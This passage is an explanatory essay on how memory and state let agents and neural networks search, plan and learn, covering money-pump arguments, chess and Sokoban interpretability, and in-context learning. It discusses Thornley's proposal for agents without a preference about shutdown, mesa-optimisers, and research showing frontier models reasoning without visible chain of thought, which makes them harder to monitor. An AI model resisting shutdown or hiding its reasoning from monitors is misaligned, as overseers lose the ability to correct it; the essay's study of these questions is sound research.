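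Even a simple goal can require unbounded memory. Suppose a guard must spend half its time, in the long run, in each of two buildings an hour's walk apart. A guard with finite memory that keeps visiting both will lose some fixed share of its time to walking. If each stay lasts 100 hours, the guard spends 49.5 per cent of its time in each building. Longer stays bring this closer to half, but no fixed length reaches it. A guard that can count without limit can stay one hour in each building, then two, then three. After 100 rounds, it has spent 5,050 hours in each building and 200 hours walking, and the share lost to walking continues to shrink towards zero. In the long run, this adds only about half a percentage point to each building's share compared with fixed stays of 100 hours.

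In 2005 Gimbert and Zielonka characterised the objectives for which both players can play optimally without memory. One consequence is that if neither player needs memory in games where they make all the moves, neither needs it in two-player games. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (2020) extends this to finite memory, where the same memory structure works on every graph. It notes that practical applications increasingly involve complex or multiple objectives, which almost always require memory.

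### Preferences that depend on the path

Philosophers and economists often describe an agent's goals as preferences between options. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it holds the option it started with and has less money. This is called a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have had for free. Many AI safety researchers have concluded that an agent risks such losses unless it maximises a utility function, which gives each outcome a single score.

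The researcher John Wentworth once argued that internal state provides a way out. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he later wrote with David Lorell, summarises the argument before rejecting it. Its example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom, while John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but they refuse any swap involving anchovy. A utility function that treated each refusal as a tie would have to score mushroom and pepperoni equally, which contradicts their shared preference.

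The pair's choices depend on the order of the offers. If they start with plain cheese, which both like least, they accept whichever of anchovy and pepperoni is offered first and then refuse the other. Yet no series of trades can leave them worse off, because they accept only swaps that make both of them better off. Wentworth proposed that any system with preferences like these could be modelled as a committee whose members each have a veto.

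The pizza example needs no internal memory, since the pizza on the table reflects all the relevant history. Wentworth's main interest was financial markets, where the state is harder to see. Two markets with the same total holdings may accept different trades because the holdings are divided differently among the traders. Adding that division to the description would remove the path dependence, just as adding the last room did for the patroller.

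### Remembering refused options

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses memory more directly. Suppose an agent prefers a Fabergé egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A−), but has no preference between either of these and a long-lost wedding album (B). Philosophers call such preferences incomplete.

Now someone offers the agent a choice between taking A and going on to a second choice, between B and A−. An agent that picks at random whenever it has no preference has a one-in-four chance of ending up with A−, although it could have had A. Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down:

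| Present choice | Already turned down | What the agent may take |
|---|---|---|
| B or A− | nothing | either |
| B or A− | A | B only |

The present choice is the same in both rows but the permitted answers differ, so the rule requires memory. The agent need not remember every option it has refused. If its preferences are transitive, it can discard any refused option that is worse than another refused option.

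A memoryless agent could also escape this particular trap. It could always choose B over A−, though it would then have a preference where it previously had none. Or it could look ahead, notice that it might later take A−, and accept A at once. But looking ahead does not always work. Gustafsson, a philosopher who argues that rational preferences must be complete, uses a longer series of offers. If A−− is the egg minus two dollars and B− the album minus one, the series runs:

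1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A−−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Take A or B−.

A cautious agent without memory reasons backwards from step 4. It might take B− there, so it would take B at step 3. At step 2 it might take A−− or go on to B. Going on from step 1 therefore risks A−− and offers nothing the agent prefers to A−, so it takes A−. It has lost a dollar, because it could have refused three offers and taken A. An agent that follows Thornley's rule knows that it will not accept A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B. Going on can therefore lead only to A or B, neither of which is worse than A−.

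Thornley also shows that the rule never forces an agent to choose against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule excluded B, because B is worse than a refused option A, and left only C, which is worse than B. Then everything on offer would be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have refused A.

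### Is it rational to care about refused options?

Gustafsson replies that even if the agent remembers that the egg was once available without the fee, this gives it no reason to reject A−, because that option is gone by the time the agent chooses between B and A−. This follows from decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still available matter to what is rational now. Gustafsson adds that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify the rule, because an agent could avoid them equally well by having complete preferences.

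*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* includes the complaint that separability amounts to assuming agents have no memory. One reply is that the memoryless setting is only a toy problem, and that adding memory doesn't settle whether an agent should have an ordering over outcomes. The complaint is slightly too strong, because separability lets an agent remember facts that help it predict what its present options will lead to. But separability rules out treating two identical sets of prospects differently because of how the agent reached them, which is what Thornley's rule does.

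Thornley (2025) answers in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that the dispute about rationality matters little to an engineer. It is certainly possible to make a plan and stick to it, so the practical question is whether training can produce agents that do so. This seems right about behaviour, but it does not address Gustafsson's claim about rationality.

Wentworth and Lorell object on different grounds, arguing in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. In their example, John could agree to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy if his friend David stopped vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The friends can randomise the agreement so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain, and the pair now has one fixed ranking. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge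 that the friends in their example ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they make the agreement.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for agents that compare whole plans. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent chooses one that was not previously worse than any other currently acceptable plan. The paper proves that agents following this rule avoid sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty, without completing their preferences.

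A remaining worry is that a growing list of refusals might eventually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. The same article compares this to a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of the hay was arbitrary. The article proves that, for agents that do not foresee their later choices, no completion occurs unless new options appear, and some gaps always remain.

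Thornley wants to preserve such gaps so that an AI agent has no preference about when people shut it down, and therefore no reason to resist. The proposed training method puts the agent in nearly the patroller's position. The agent receives less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time, but it cannot observe or remember its earlier choices. If it could remember them, it could alternate between lengths, but without memory it does best by choosing at random, which is what Thornley means by having no preference. The method creates the gaps by withholding memory of past choices, whereas the defence against money pumps requires an agent that can remember its plan.

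## Search within one forward pass and search spread over many

Memory can give a program working space, even for a task that involves no hidden facts and no reference to the past. Most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, for example, because they have to keep each partial result until the final addition. Similarly, a program that searches by examining candidates one after another has to keep the best one so far while it scores the next.

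### Saved results as extra time

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that statefulness makes training more likely to produce a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself runs a search. Search is slow, and training tends to avoid slow algorithms if a network has to finish all its work before it produces an output. A network that can save intermediate results and return to them later has much more time. The paper's simple example was a recurrent network. It also described a network that stores information from one run of a task to the next, but called such an architecture "completely hypothetical" at the time.

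Like most of the 2018 argument about classifiers, this one concerns likelihood, but the reason is different. According to the 2018 post, memory helps when earlier inputs are good evidence about what comes next. Here memory can help even if the input never changes, because it gives the network more time. Search without state is still possible under this argument, as long as the search is short enough to finish before the output.

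### Lookup tables and algorithms

Some people hold the stronger view that a frozen feedforward network, which keeps nothing between inputs and passes information only forwards through its layers, does not differ in any important way from a lookup table. On this view, a system such as the Go program AlphaGo searches only through the tree-search program around its network. Without that program, the network would only return stored answers. Some who are drawn to this view add that recurrence might be enough to let a network search by itself.

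The view is right about behaviour. A frozen feedforward network computes a function, and we can write any function with finitely many inputs as a table. But a function only pairs inputs with outputs, while an algorithm is a procedure for getting from one to the other, and many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. A program could store the product of every pair, or it could do long multiplication. Both methods would return 254,334 for 437 × 582, but only long multiplication produces the partial results 874, 34,960 and 218,500 on the way. If someone changed one of these before the final addition, the answer would change by the same amount.

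Search is a kind of algorithm, so the fact that a table could give the same answers as a network does not settle whether the network searches. The theorem that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function does not settle it either, because the theorem concerns inputs and outputs, and a network could match a search program's outputs by memorisation.

A chess network could also fall between a table and a search. It might use thousands of heuristics, such as favouring a knight move that attacks two pieces, which work even in positions that were not in its training data. Hubinger and colleagues agreed that a purely tabular model, which learns each output independently, can never be a mesa-optimiser. But they thought an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like an internal tree search.

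### Searching now or searching in advance

A direct optimiser searches afresh for each input. In amortised optimisation, an earlier process, usually training, does most of the computation and produces a function that goes straight from an input to a good answer. The word "amortised" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of an asset over the years it is used. A chess engine that builds a search tree is a direct optimiser. The searchless chess transformer of 2024 is mostly amortised, because it learned from Stockfish's earlier calculations.

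Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of when each approach pays. Suppose a system will face N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. The optimisation applied to each one is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimisation that training can apply, x is the amount the trained system applies when it runs, and f(x) is the amount training must use to build a system that can apply x. All three are measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has to divide its tuning among all N situations, but a search at run time can focus on the current one.

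As an illustration, let P be 1,000,000 and f(x) be 1,000x, and suppose limited running time keeps x to 100 at most.

| Kinds of situation, N | No search (x = 0) | Search (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 190 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100.9 |

Search is wasteful in a narrow task but accounts for nearly all of the system's performance in a very varied one. State matters in this model because it raises the limit on x. If saved results let the system run long enough to reach x = 500, the total for 10,000 situations would rise from 190 to 550.

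The two approaches often work together. Leela Chess Zero uses a network to guide its tree search, and its developers train that network to predict how often the search visits each move. A single forward pass then approximates the result of a long search. A network trained this way might produce this approximation entirely with heuristics, or it might do some searching of its own.

### Look-ahead in Leela

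Jenner and colleagues ran their version of Leela's network, which takes only the current position as input, without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, since these might need only simple heuristics. They also discarded puzzles the main network got wrong, because they would not have known which line of play to look for inside it. About 22,500 remained. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

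To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the position, for example one with a piece added or removed. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. Doing this at layer 10 for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example, counting Black's reply as the second move) reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size would lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

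The third move's square mattered most in the middle layers and the first move's square in the late ones, so something must carry information between the two squares. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head (one of the attention operations that run side by side in a layer) that seems to do this. Cutting only its connection from the third move's square to the first move's square reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting its other 4,095 connections between squares all at once had much less effect.

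They also trained a probe, a decoder like those in the ForageWorld study, to identify the third move's square from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. The other two experiments show that the network also uses this information, much as changing 34,960 in the multiplication would show that the final sum depends on it.

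These results don't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues also traced only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas search involves comparing several.

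*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* provides some evidence that a chess network compares lines of play. In an analysis of 609 puzzles, altering squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose another. The fifth move influenced the network's choice in many kinds of puzzle, while the seventh left only faint traces and seemed to be near the limit of its look-ahead.

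But a network can look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* identifies 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output preferred another, usually quieter, move. Signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and adjusting the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the solutions. The training objective doesn't explain these errors, because Leela's training search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move. In these positions, the network appears to contain a working piece of search that is overridden by a learned bias towards caution.

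### Planning in Sokoban networks

Leela's network starts its computation afresh at every move. Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban show what can happen when a network continues an unfinished computation instead. The player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The whole board is visible, so some memoryless policy is optimal, and any benefit from memory must come from the computation it saves or extends.

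In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play the game without giving it a model of the rules or a search procedure. The version that later researchers studied most has three recurrent layers and runs them three times per move, for nine layers in sequence, then carries its activations over to the next move. Guez and colleagues found that the network solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

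In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and found that six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The network receives the same picture of the board at each of these steps, so a memoryless network would repeat the same calculation and gain nothing.

The trained network also delays on its own. Early in a level, the player often walks in a circle before pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to decode the network's planned moves, and found that the plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. They concluded that the network had learned to put off irreversible pushes until it had computed more. A fixed memoryless rule could not delay this way, because it would send the player round the same circle for ever.

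Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction next. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the network had five extra steps before moving, the decoded routes increasingly matched what the player later did.

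To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations to suppress the short route and suggest the start of the long one. Altering the third layer's activations made the player take the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels and push a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random alterations of similar size had these effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively.

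#### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights. The network's hidden state contains 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the board. Of these, 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

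1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small filters extend these marks along the board, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow.
4. Where two routes compete for the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

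In one level, the network's planned route ran into a wall, so the network backed up and found a way round. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the route went through the wall instead.

They also measured how much the network depends on plans carried over from earlier moves. They reset chosen channels so that these held only what the network could recompute from a single observation. Resetting the 59 plan channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while resetting the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Resetting a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels reset does not fully explain the difference. This shows that the trained network relies heavily on its state, though a network trained without state might find another way to plan.

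#### Is this a search?

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. They had found no representation of a plan's value. The 2025 paper instead presents the network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist. In the slides for a 2026 talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

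The later conclusion rests on better evidence, which identifies the backtracking and the competition between routes. But the objective is still hard to find. Training penalised the network 0.1 points per step, yet the plan channels do not represent a route's length. Shorter routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target before longer routes have finished growing. According to the slides, the network has only "sort of a value function". Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, so whether the network meets it depends on whether this competition between routes can count as scoring them.

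### How many steps fit in one pass

A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in one pass when each step needs the result of the one before. Wider layers let the network do more work in parallel, such as examining many chess moves at once, but they do not increase the number of steps it can do in sequence.

Suppose 100 numbered boxes each contain the number of another box. The task is to start at box 1, follow the numbers for 50 jumps, and report the final box. If each layer makes one jump, a 15-layer network can make only 15 jumps in one forward pass.

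A network using a more efficient method could do it in six layers. The first layer works out where two jumps lead from every box. The next four layers combine these results to get four, eight, sixteen and thirty-two jumps. Fifty is 2 + 16 + 32, so the network can apply the two-jump and sixteen-jump results to box 1 along the way and use the sixth layer for the last 32 jumps. This method has to work out jumps from all 100 boxes, including many not on the path. So the number of layers isn't a simple limit on how many steps ahead a network can compute. But computer scientists have long suspected that some tasks have no such shortcut.

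In Leela, much of the playing strength appears only near the end of the pass. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a tournament between versions of the network that chose moves from different layers. The version that used 12 layers had a rating of 1117, the one that used 14 had 1670, and the full network of 15 had 2268. Part of the gap may be because the network was trained to produce moves only from its last layer, so the ratings don't measure the value of depth alone.

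State helps overcome the limit because each pass can continue from where the last one stopped. In the Sokoban network, the filters extend a route by only a few squares each time the three layers run, so a long route may need more computation than the network does in one move. Giving the network five extra steps before its first move adds 45 sequential layers to the usual nine.

More time alone does not guarantee a longer plan, because the activations along a route can fade before its two ends meet. The network learned on 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the strength of the route-extending filters by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable.

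### Written reasoning as extended computation

A language model has the same limit each time it produces a token, even though its key-value cache stores results from earlier tokens. Each layer can use only what lower layers computed, for the current token or for previous ones. A result that first appears in the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only through the token the model writes, which becomes input to the next pass.

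Written reasoning uses this route. In the puzzle with the boxes, a model that could make only one jump per pass could write down the number of each box it reaches, and it would have the answer after fifty numbers. If it wrote fifty dots instead, it would still get fifty more passes, but it couldn't complete a longer chain of steps because the dots wouldn't record any results for later passes to use. Each written token, chosen from 100,000 options, also conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations in a pass contain many thousands of numbers.

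A model can also search in writing, by proposing an approach, checking it, and abandoning it if it fails. The text records what the model has already tried. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares such a model to Leela's network because both guide a search. The model's search is through possible chains of reasoning, and reinforcement learning trains it on the chains that succeed. This training is another example of amortised optimisation, and it may let the model do in one pass what it previously had to write out.

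Stronger models do seem to need less written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. We can't tell from better answers alone whether these models run longer searches inside each pass or have learned shortcuts that make the searches unnecessary. Researchers would have to examine the activations, as they did for chess and Sokoban.

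### Planning with no state between moves

Bush and colleagues also trained a feedforward network to play Sokoban. It has 24 blocks, each with two layers of filters. These 48 layers run in sequence, and the recurrent network runs through about as many in five moves.

The probes found plans in this network too. Their predictions of where boxes would go improved until about the tenth block, and those of where the player would go improved until about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first plans how the boxes will move and then how the player must move them. In one level, the first layer's plan sent two boxes to the same target, and later layers redirected one of them. Altering the activations also changed the player's route, as it had in the recurrent network. Bush and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the network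 had not reached a successful plan by the tenth layer.

There is also a general reason to expect that a feedforward network can do this. A feedforward network can do the same calculation as a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps on an unchanging input, if it has a separate copy of the recurrent network's layers for each step. The state that the recurrent network carried between steps becomes activations passed between layers, which disappear when the pass ends.

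Search therefore needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, but not state between inputs. A deep enough frozen classifier could run a search for every picture and retain nothing afterwards. State between inputs helps when a search is too long for one pass, or when its length varies so much that building enough layers for the hardest case would be wasteful. An inspector who confirms that a network keeps nothing between inputs can conclude that any search inside it is limited in length, but not that there is no search.

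## Learning that continues after the weights are frozen

A search can discard its intermediate results once it has an answer, but learning has to carry something from one experience to the next. During training, the weights carry it. Freezing the weights ends learning in an image classifier, but a recurrent network can still learn because it can keep a record of recent events in its activations, and training can give it weights that make good use of that record.

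### Keeping count of wins and losses

Researchers often study this with slot machines like those of the gambler in the first section. They call the task a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In the simplest version, the player has two levers, or arms, and a limited number of pulls. The player must divide the pulls between exploring (finding out how often each arm pays) and exploiting (pulling the arm that seems better).

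Suppose the player starts with a uniform prior, which treats every win rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The correct bookkeeping for one arm then needs only two counters, α and β, which both start at 1. A win adds one to α, a loss adds one to β, and the estimated chance of winning the next pull is α/(α + β). With three wins and one loss, the counters change like this:

| Pull | Result | α | β | Estimated win rate |
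|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the first | – | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | win | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | win | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | loss | 3 | 2 | 3/5 |
| 4 | win | 4 | 2 | 4/6 |

The final estimate is lower than the arm's observed win rate of three-quarters because the starting values act like one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. The order of the results doesn't affect the estimate. But the player needs both counters, not just the estimate. Counters of 40 and 20 also give 4/6, but one more win would raise that estimate only to 0.67, compared with 0.71 for counters of 4 and 2. A network with frozen weights that receives only the latest result has to carry these numbers, or something equivalent, in its activations.

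The player's best choice depends on the number of pulls left as well as the counters. Suppose one arm is known to win 60 per cent of the time and the other is untried, with an estimated win rate of 50 per cent. With three pulls left, staying with the known arm averages 1.80 wins, while trying the new one first and then playing as well as possible averages 1.78. With four pulls left, trying the new arm is better, by 2.43 to 2.40, because the player has more time to use what the first pull reveals.

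If both win rates are drawn from the uniform prior, a memoryless player wins half its pulls on average, however it chooses. A player told which arm is better wins two-thirds on average, so learning can raise the average win rate by at most one-sixth.

### Training a network to explore

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on a long series of two-armed bandits, each with new win rates. At every step, the network received its previous action and the reward that followed. They then fixed the weights and gave it new bandits to play for 100 pulls each. The network tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the win rates were 60 and 40 per cent than when they were 75 and 25. It performed about as well as standard algorithms designed for bandit problems.

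Since the weights could not change during the test, the improvement had to come from the activations. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning algorithm has produced another. They argue that three conditions are together sufficient for it:

- The network has a memory, in the form of recurrent activations that can carry information about past actions and rewards.
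- A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights.
- It trains on a series of related tasks instead of a single task.

The need for memory follows from the bookkeeping above. The tasks must vary because a network that always faced the same bandit could store "pull the left arm" in its weights and choose correctly without using its rewards. Reinforcement learning matters less for adaptation in general. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks with ordinary supervised learning to predict the next observation in a sequence, and these networks also adapted to each new sequence.

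What a network learns to do depends on the problems it trains on. In another version of the experiment, the two win rates always added up to 100 per cent, so a loss on the left arm was also evidence for the right arm. A network trained on these linked bandits found the better arm sooner than one trained on independent bandits.

Wang and colleagues also tested a network on bandits that alternated between stable periods and periods when the win rates kept changing. People give more weight to recent results when the rates are changing, and the network did too, although its weights were fixed. About 37 per cent of its memory units tracked how changeable the bandit was. Wang and colleagues report that the network adjusted its choices at a rate orders of magnitude above the learning rate of 0.00005 used in training. One rate measures changes in an estimate and the other measures changes in weights,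 so the size of the gap means little. But the trained network could respond to a handful of results, whereas training needed an enormous number.

The paper's larger proposal is that the brain's dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly through its own activity.

### How close the networks come to optimal play

A player is Bayes-optimal if it starts with the correct prior, updates it correctly and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal players on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps. They chose tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from optimal, and in the examples shown it remained so when the tasks ran for 30 steps.

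Similar behaviour can come from different algorithms, so they also compared the internal states. In the bandit tasks, the network's state has 512 numbers, while a player that only counts wins and losses needs four. Mikulik and colleagues trained a translator between the two kinds of state and then tested it in both directions:

1. They translated the network's activations into the optimal player's state and let the optimal player act from there. The outputs were nearly the same as the network's own.
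2. They translated the optimal player's state into activations and let the network act from there. The match was often worse.

They suspect that the network stores more information than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts of heads and tails, so they leave an optimal predictor in the same state, but the network may represent them differently. If it does, no function of the counts can recover both sets of activations.

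Some of the supporting measurements are only weak evidence that training compressed the history into a few counts. A few dimensions accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variation in the trained networks' states, but also for 93 to 98 per cent in untrained networks. In the bandit tasks, even untrained states could be translated into counts fairly well, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state for every history. The stronger evidence is that the trained networks' outputs depend on the translated information in nearly the right way.

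Mikulik and colleagues tested the effect of limited memory by training feedforward networks that saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows reduced performance dramatically. A window covering the whole episode restored almost all of the performance in some tasks, but in others performance levelled off at a lower point, so access to the full record did not guarantee that a network would use it well.

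Even a window of one step can help, though. A player that sees only its last action and result can repeat an arm after a win and switch after a loss. This rule wins about 59 per cent of pulls in a long game, averaged over all pairs of win rates, and so achieves more than half of the possible gain over a memoryless player. But its win rate stops improving after the first few pulls.

### Is it learning, or only a good policy?

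In 2020 a popular post on the Alignment Forum presented Wang and colleagues' work as a fairly clear example of training that produces a mesa-optimiser. Rohin Shah objected strongly. The win rates in a bandit problem are hidden, so any good policy must depend on past results. Shah compared this to a program for the video game Pong, whose moves have to depend on where the ball is. If training works, it should find something close to the best policy, which for bandits explores and then exploits. On this view, readers who already expected reinforcement learning to solve bandits had learned nothing new.

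Shah did not deny that the network learns through changes in its activations, but objected that this is no evidence that the weights contain a search algorithm. Another commenter pointed out that a simple rule might be enough to explain the learning, such as usually repeating whichever action had earned the most reward over the last ten steps. Hubinger agreed that the results provided no new information about the inner structure of networks.

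Even Bayes-optimal play doesn't require search. In a 20-pull game with two arms, the four counters, which track wins and losses on each arm, have only 8,855 possible combinations before a pull. The counters and a lookup table with one entry for each combination could therefore play perfectly. Training can calculate the table in advance.

#### Why the learning happens inside the network

Demski wondered why training would build a second learning algorithm inside a system that already had one. Hubinger answered that training can use the result of an action only after the network has acted, so if good play in an episode requires learning during that episode, the network has to do the learning itself.

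A commenter replied that engineers could update the weights after every observation, so any lasting change could in principle be a change of weights instead. The commenter argued that weight updates are still a poor way to keep track of one episode, because training moves the weights in small steps, while activations can change to the new counts in one step.

The details of Mikulik and colleagues' training favour this explanation for bandits. Their program processed five pulls at a time, so it could have updated the weights several times during a 20-pull game. But each update combined 16 stretches of play and used a very small learning rate, so it could not have adapted the network to the arms of one particular game. Once the weights are frozen, Hubinger's conclusion holds in any case, because the learning can no longer come from weight updates.

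#### Demski's weather forecasts

Demski used a series of imaginary climates to show how hard it is to say where prediction ends and learning begins:

1. Most days are sunny, but rainy days always come in pairs. A trained forecaster knows this, and nobody would say that it is still learning.
2. Rain can last longer, and a rainy day makes rain more likely tomorrow. One wet day now improves the forecaster's performance in wet weather, which looks a little like learning from a single example.
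3. The longer the rain has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. The forecaster keeps getting better at predicting rain as it sees more of it.
4. The rules themselves drift. Sometimes wet and dry days alternate, sometimes they follow a repeating pattern, and sometimes long wet spells become more likely to end. A good forecaster has to work out the current rule from recent days.

The last forecaster resembles a general learning algorithm, but it got there by small steps from one that only knew a fixed pattern. The amount of memory doesn't separate learning from knowing a fixed pattern either. In the first climate, the forecaster must remember whether today's rain is the first or second day of a pair. In the second, it needs only today's weather, so a memoryless function can produce what looks like learning from a single example.

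Demski still leaned towards a real distinction between learning a new task and locating one the system already knows. A language model that sees three sums in its prompt has probably recognised that the text calls for arithmetic, rather than learned arithmetic from them. Another commenter thought the difference was one of degree, like that between warm and hot water.

#### An experiment on recognising and learning

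Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both kinds of behaviour in a very small transformer. They trained it to predict sequences that move among ten states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one, as in Demski's second climate. They varied how many different sets of transition probabilities they used in training.

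When there were few sets, the network stored them all in its weights. Given a new sequence, it identified which set had produced it and used the stored probabilities. This needed little evidence, but it failed on sequences from sets outside the training data. When there were many sets, the network learned to find earlier visits to the current state in the sequence and count what came next. In the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, B has followed A twice and C once, so the network would give B a higher probability than C. This method also worked on unfamiliar sets.

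The two methods used different circuits. With an intermediate number of sets, the network first learned to count, but with further training it switched to recognising familiar sets and could no longer handle new ones. In this setting, Demski's distinction corresponds to a difference inside the network. It may not always do so, because Gibson and colleagues also found that a simplified version of the recognising circuit can generalise with the right architecture.

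### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models adapt to examples in much the same way. A prompt might contain "cheval: horse, chien: dog, chat:", and the model continues with "cat". This is called in-context learning. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, the weights stay frozen and only the hidden states change as the model processes the prompt. (Whether the prompt itself should count as the system's state is a separate question.)

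One explanation is that the model runs its own training procedure on the examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single layer of simplified attention can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce the loss.

Suppose the prompt gives two examples of a hidden rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks about 3. The rule is to double the number. A learner that predicts w × x, starts from w = 0 and takes one step to reduce its squared errors gets

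w = η × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 10η

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, w is 1 and the prediction for 3 is 3. An attention layer can get this number without ever storing w. It uses each example's input as the key, its answer as the value and the 3 as the query. It multiplies each value by its key and by the query, adds up the results and scales them by 0.1:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

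The layer can also subtract its own predictions from the example answers, leaving errors of 1 and 2. The next layer treats these errors as new answers and adds its result to the previous prediction, which is equivalent to a second step:

| After layer | Errors left on the examples | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

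The prediction approaches 6, the correct answer, while the network's actual weights never change. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that ordinary training on such tasks can produce these same weights, so a human doesn't have to design them.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the idea to models that predict the next item in a sequence. Their hypothesis is that the forward pass constructs an objective from the earlier items and then solves it, which would make the model a mesa-optimiser. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* notes that it was still unclear whether realistic training would lead to the ideal version of such an algorithm.

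#### Can the network change its objective?

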